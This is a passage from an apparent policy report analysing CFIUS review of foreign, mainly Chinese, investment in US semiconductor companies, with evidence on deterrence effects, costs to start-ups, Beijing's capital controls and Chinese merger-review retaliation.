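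A takeover is more dangerous than a new office or plant, however. The buyer gets the company's designs, test results and contracts, while a new office starts without them and breaks the law if its staff bring them along. Export controls already restrict what American engineers can share with Chinese colleagues. A new plant also adds to supply, at least at first, whereas a takeover puts an existing supplier under foreign control.

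After it opens, a subsidized Chinese factory could undercut American competitors until customers depended on it, then raise prices or stop supplying them in a crisis. CFIUS would have no new purchase to review when that happened. This risk is a better argument for extending its authority than the fear of lost know-how, but officials would have to predict market conditions many years ahead.

Requiring approval for every new building or production line would also affect investments that the government wants, such as the fabs that TSMC is building in Arizona and Samsung in Texas with billions of dollars in federal support. Companies might delay construction or choose another country. The government can already attach conditions to many large chip plants through its grants, but these conditions don't apply to companies that don't seek funding.

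CFIUS would also need far more staff to review greenfield projects. It already has a backlog of complicated cases and visits few of the companies whose agreements it monitors. Greenfield projects have no obvious moment for review, because a company may rent an office first, hire a team the next year and buy equipment later. Congress would have to decide which step should trigger a filing, such as hiring the tenth engineer or installing the first machine.

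A narrower law could cover only new businesses controlled by investors from adversary countries, and only in a short list of fields such as chips, chip equipment and AI. It would not cover TSMC or Samsung, and it would produce a manageable number of cases. But a Chinese company could still hire the engineers to work remotely for an office in Singapore, and then export controls and trade secret law would again be the main protection.

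## Evidence on what the reviews achieve and what they cost

Researchers have fairly good evidence that CFIUS reviews led to fewer foreign purchases of sensitive American companies. They have much less evidence on whether this held back Chinese chip makers, which could also develop the technology themselves or buy it elsewhere. Most of the effects they have measured are costs, partly because lost investment is easier to count than prevented leaks of technology.

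### Takeovers after the 2007 reform

Godsell, Lel and Miller studied the 2007 act that put CFIUS into statute. The act deterred foreign acquisitions across much of the economy and lowered the value of American companies, according to CoxToday, a publication of Southern Methodist University's business school. The researchers used data from 1990 to 2016 to compare listed companies in 61 industries that CFIUS considered critical with companies in other industries. After the act, the yearly chance of a foreign takeover fell by about half a percentage point in the critical industries relative to the others, a large effect given that the average takeover rate in the sample was 2.1 percent a year.

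Takeovers by American buyers, which CFIUS does not review, did not fall. The drop in foreign takeovers was also larger among companies with many patents. Both results suggest that the reform caused the drop, but its regulations took effect in November 2008, during the financial crisis, which may have hurt some industries more than others. The study also covers only takeovers worth at least $100 million, so it leaves out purchases of small toolmakers such as Akrion.

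Capkun and Grazioli (2024), in *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment*, limited the financial crisis's effect on their results by studying individual refusals. They found 23 cases from 2008 to 2019 in which the President blocked the purchase of a listed company or the parties abandoned it after CFIUS objected. After a refusal, foreign takeovers of companies with products similar to the target's fell relative to takeovers of other listed companies, and American buyers did not make up the difference.

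Chinese companies were the buyers in 21 of those cases, and 19 of the cases date from the 2016 election campaign or later. The results may therefore partly reflect the wider conflict between the United States and China, including the tariffs that began in 2018. But refusals could plausibly deter other buyers. Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said even the possibility of an investigation can have a chilling effect, according to ITIF's *Why the Committee on Foreign Investment in the US Has Been Getting Busier* (2024).

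### Start-ups and technology deals after FIRRMA

*Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) reviews research on FIRRMA, including Paine's study of venture capital. She found that Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer start-ups in the industries the act affected most, relative to other industries.

This comparison controls for anything that drove Chinese investors out of every American industry equally, but not for pressures concentrated in the industries covered by the filing requirement. An investor might have avoided an American chip start-up because of export controls or political hostility even without that requirement.

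*Selective Scrutiny*, a study of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, found that Chinese buyers sharply reduced their American purchases after FIRRMA. Buyers from countries with close intelligence ties to the United States bought at least as much as before, so American technology companies had evidently not become unattractive to foreign buyers in general. But the two groups are not perfectly comparable, because China had restricted its own companies' spending abroad a year before FIRRMA.

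### How much of the fall came from Beijing

China loosened its controls on money leaving the country in 2014, and Chinese companies went on a buying spree. It tightened them again in 2017. These figures from Rhodium Group, a research firm that tracks Chinese investment, cover all American industries, including the hotels and cinemas that were popular purchases before 2017:

| Period | Chinese direct investment in the United States |
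|---|---|
| 2016 | About $45 billion in completed deals, a record |
| 2017 | $29 billion in completed deals, but only $8.7 billion in newly announced acquisitions |
| First half of 2018 | 39 deals worth about $1.8 billion |
| 2025 | Less than $3 billion announced |

The 2016 figure is calculated from the 35 percent fall that Rhodium reported for 2017, and the 2018 value is the number of deals multiplied by their average size.

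Rhodium Group's *Chinese FDI in the US in 2017* (2018) attributed that year's decline mainly to Beijing's crackdown and secondarily to American regulation. New acquisitions fell by more than 90 percent, far more than CFIUS refusals alone could explain. But Quartz's *Chinese investment in the US crashed in Trump's first year in office* reported that Rhodium had counted seven failed deals that would have brought in at least $7 billion or $8 billion more. If those deals had closed in 2017, completed investment would have fallen by about 18 percent instead of 35, so failed approvals could account for up to half of the drop.

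Comparing countries also helps separate the two causes, since Beijing's controls applied to Chinese investment everywhere. Rhodium Group's *Trump Heads to China* found that in the first nine months of 2017, new Chinese deals fell by only 23 percent outside the United States. In other rich countries, mostly in Western Europe, new deals had already returned to 2016 levels. Beijing's controls cannot explain why Chinese buyers returned to Europe but not to the United States.

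Chinese investment in the United States remains 90 percent below its 2014–2017 peak, compared with a 57 percent drop worldwide, the South China Morning Post reported from Rhodium's figures. Europe received nearly a quarter of all Chinese foreign investment in 2025, while the United States received about €3 billion, according to MERICS and Rhodium Group's *COFDI Update 2026* (2026).

CFIUS is responsible for only part of this gap. *Why Chinese FDI in the US Won't Rebound* (Meyer, Hanemann and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had canceled, paused or delayed more than half of the Chinese clean-technology investment announced in the United States since 2022. It attributes this to tariffs, weaker subsidies and local opposition, among other things. Many of these projects were new factories, which CFIUS normally cannot review.

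CFIUS probably did more to reduce Chinese deals for chip companies than to reduce Chinese investment overall. Meyer and colleagues note that Beijing's 2017 blacklist covered real estate, gaming and entertainment, while American scrutiny concentrated on technology. The Chinese government wanted its companies to acquire chip technology, so its capital controls are a weaker explanation for the disappearance of chip deals.

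### Does stopping an investment stop the knowledge?

Foreign investors learn from the companies they fund. Paine and colleagues describe research on foreign companies that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. After an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country, and the investor became more likely to cite the start-up's patents. The effect was strongest when the investor's country was behind in that field. Investments by Chinese companies were associated with two to three times the average knowledge spillover.

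Patents don't capture most of the know-how that worries CFIUS. A company may also invest in a field because it already plans to work there, in which case some of the later patents would have appeared anyway. Even so, the patents are reasonable evidence that restricting investment cuts off one way foreign companies acquire know-how.

The best test of whether FIRRMA slowed any company's progress comes from biotechnology. Before the act, when the same Chinese investor backed an American and a Chinese start-up working on similar therapies, progress at one tended to accompany progress at the other. After the act, this link weakened and the Chinese start-ups fell further behind. Nobody has published a similar result for chips. Chip makers can take apart a rival's product and hire its engineers, so losing an investor may affect them less than it affects a drug developer, or at least differently.

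Kateeva, an American equipment company, illustrates what a foreign investor can gain. It developed a machine that prints the light-emitting materials in OLED screens. In 2016, when American venture firms were losing interest in expensive hardware, it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL. A 2019 loan strengthened the Chinese investors' control. Senior engineers began to leave, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move toward China. CFIUS did not have the power to review minority stakes of this kind in 2016. If it had been able to stop the investment, it might have prevented this outcome. But Kateeva probably needed the money to survive, so the United States might have lost the company anyway.

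### Substitutes for blocked purchases

Some blocked buyers found another company to buy. Canyon Bridge acquired Britain's Imagination after the United States blocked its bid for Lattice. Imagination did not replace Lattice, because the two companies design different kinds of chips.

China also developed substitutes at home. AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker that was already working on deposition machines like Aixtron's, became a leading supplier to Chinese LED makers within about two years of President Obama's order. This suggests the order did little to slow Chinese LED production. It is weaker evidence about chips for radar or power supplies, which need better material than ordinary lighting does.

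Chinese toolmakers as a group have won a growing share of orders from Chinese chip factories. NAURA, which bought Akrion, and AMEC are among the largest. That growth is hard to use as a verdict on CFIUS, for several reasons:

- American export controls gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers after October 2022.
- The Chinese government subsidized both the toolmakers and their customers.
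- Chinese companies hired experienced engineers and bought foreign machines that they could study.
- CFIUS had allowed some purchases before it became stricter.

A rising market share could mean that blocked purchases pushed China to invest more at home, or that Chinese toolmakers would have grown even faster if they had been able to buy American rivals. A better test would compare China's progress in the kinds of tools whose makers it was allowed to buy with its progress in the kinds whose makers it was not, but there have been too few deals for that. The main public cases are two clearances, Mattson and Akrion, and two refusals, Aixtron and Xcerra, and all four companies made different machines.

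Research on export controls gives some support to the idea that restrictions encourage domestic development in the targeted country. Paine and colleagues cite a study of a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of products with military uses. Imports of those products fell and stayed lower, but the affected Chinese companies became more likely to invest in research and to hold patents. Blocking a takeover could have a similar effect, though it is less restrictive, since the Chinese company can usually still buy the American company's products.

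### What refusals cost American companies

Capkun and Grazioli found that a company's shares fell by an average of 6 percent within a few days after its sale to a foreign buyer was refused, after allowing for general market movements. Shares in similar companies fell by about 3 percent over the next month and 9 percent over six months. The first drop is the most convincing of these results because other news had less time to affect prices.

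These losses are not always permanent. Lattice and Xcerra both later became worth more than their Chinese bidders had offered. But an owner who needed to sell at the time could not have counted on that. Losing foreign bidders can also lower a company's sale price even when no one files with CFIUS.

Capkun and Grazioli also found that similar companies cut their capital spending by about 20 percent after a refusal. Companies that already had trouble raising money accounted for most of the cut, which supports the explanation that refusals make financing harder. But 20 percent seems high for the loss of a few possible buyers. The effect was concentrated in 2017 to 2019, when tariffs and other disputes with China also gave technology companies reasons to delay investment.

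Start-ups may be more exposed, since many of their investors expect to profit by selling the company. *Shielding or Stifling?* (He, Huang and Jia, 2025) studied 2,118 young American companies with venture funding from 2008 to 2017. It identified 12 deals that CFIUS had stopped and compared start-ups in those industries with similar start-ups in sensitive industries where CFIUS had stopped none. After CFIUS first stopped a deal in an industry, start-ups' patenting there fell by about 18 percent, and by about 26 percent in each company's main field. The companies moved into new fields, but the quality of their patents there did not immediately improve.

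The industry categories in that study are very broad. For example, computer and electronic products includes chip designers along with makers of computers and medical scanners, few of which would expect to lose a Chinese buyer because CFIUS had refused a chip deal. Venture capital was also moving from hardware to software in the same years, as Paine and colleagues note in discussing Kateeva. That shift could have reduced patenting in the industries where CFIUS was most active.

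Paine's study of FIRRMA measures lost funding more directly. It found that the number of start-ups receiving venture money in the affected industries fell by about 10 percent. The drop in Chinese investment alone can't explain a fall that large. Chinese investors had taken part in only about one funding round in ten, so a 39 percent drop in their participation would have removed about 4 percent of rounds even if every round they left had collapsed.

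American venture firms seem to account for some of the rest. Those that had previously invested alongside Chinese firms reduced their American investments by about 29 percent relative to their investments abroad. Venture firms often share the risk and work of funding a start-up, so losing one partner can make the others withdraw. Start-ups that had already taken Chinese money also found it harder to raise more. Much of the detailed evidence comes from biotechnology, where Chinese investors helped American companies run drug trials in China. Losing a Chinese investor might hurt a chip start-up less, unless it hoped to sell to Chinese manufacturers.

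Delay adds to these costs. A listed company can usually wait three months for an investigation to finish, but a start-up with a few months of cash may have to accept a worse offer from an American investor. No study has estimated the cost of these delays.

Investment review may also protect managers from being replaced. *In the name of national security* (Shi and Li, 2023) argues that companies shielded from foreign takeovers can get less innovation from their research spending, because their managers face less pressure to use it well. Godsell found that companies in sensitive industries made more inefficient investments after the 2007 reform. Qualcomm's managers may have been protecting themselves when the company used CFIUS against Broadcom's bid.

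### Did China retaliate through merger reviews?

China's competition authority can review a merger between two foreign companies if both sell enough in China. This gives it power over chip deals because so many electronics factories are there. It can stop a merger without refusing it, simply by not approving it before the contract expires. Three American companies lost purchases this way:

| Buyer and target | When it ended | Fee the buyer paid |
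|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm, NXP of the Netherlands | July 2018 | $2 billion |
| Applied Materials, Kokusai Electric of Japan | March 2021 | $154 million |
| Intel, Tower Semiconductor of Israel | August 2023 | $353 million |

The Qualcomm case was almost certainly political. The deal expired less than three weeks after the first large American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. That December, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House said Xi was open to approving the purchase if the companies proposed it again. A trade meeting would not have changed the authority's objection if it had been about competition.

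China used this tactic again in October 2025, when it opened an investigation into Qualcomm's completed purchase of the Israeli chip company Autotalks. Weeks later, the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

China is much less likely to have been responding to CFIUS in particular. The American actions closest in time were tariffs and export controls. Kokusai's sale failed three months after the Commerce Department restricted exports to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and Tower's sale failed ten months after the October 2022 chip controls. Chinese officials did not publicly connect any of the three cases to a blocked investment.

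China has also approved large American chip mergers during the conflict. In January 2022 it cleared AMD's purchase of Xilinx on condition that AMD keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, much as CFIUS asks foreign buyers to keep supplying American customers. The failed mergers therefore probably resulted from the wider trade and technology conflict, and counting the $2.5 billion in fees as a cost of CFIUS reviews would overstate that cost.

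### How researchers rate investment review

AI governance researchers have written much more about export controls and monitoring computing power than about who owns chip companies. They usually treat investment review as a supporting measure. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress, recommended requiring investors from China and Russia to disclose more of their investments in sensitive technologies, including AI and semiconductors. It also recommended stronger export controls on chipmaking equipment.

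Paine and colleagues also think screening works best alongside other measures, because knowledge spreads in other ways besides investment. They point out that a government can instead restrict what a rival needs to use the knowledge, as chip export controls do. A Chinese AI company can read American research, but it needs advanced processors to apply it at scale.

Others want CFIUS to do more. *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues for a new FIRRMA that is tougher on China. ITIF thinks CFIUS pays too little attention to industries with both civilian and military uses, and that it should protect economic competitiveness as well as national security. The studies of start-ups are a reason for caution, since widening CFIUS's scope would expose more companies to the loss of foreign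 money.

Whether the benefits of the reviews exceed their costs depends on how much security damage leaked knowledge does, which nobody has measured. Paine and colleagues describe an economic model of foreign companies investing in start-ups. The model supports higher barriers if the damage is worth 2.3 percent of GDP, a figure based on past American spending on nuclear deterrence, and lower barriers if the estimate is more modest.

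In the model, restrictions also help most when the rival is moderately behind. A rival that has nearly caught up has little left to learn from an investment, and one that is very far behind cannot overtake the leader even with help. This is an argument for CFIUS to judge each chip technology separately.
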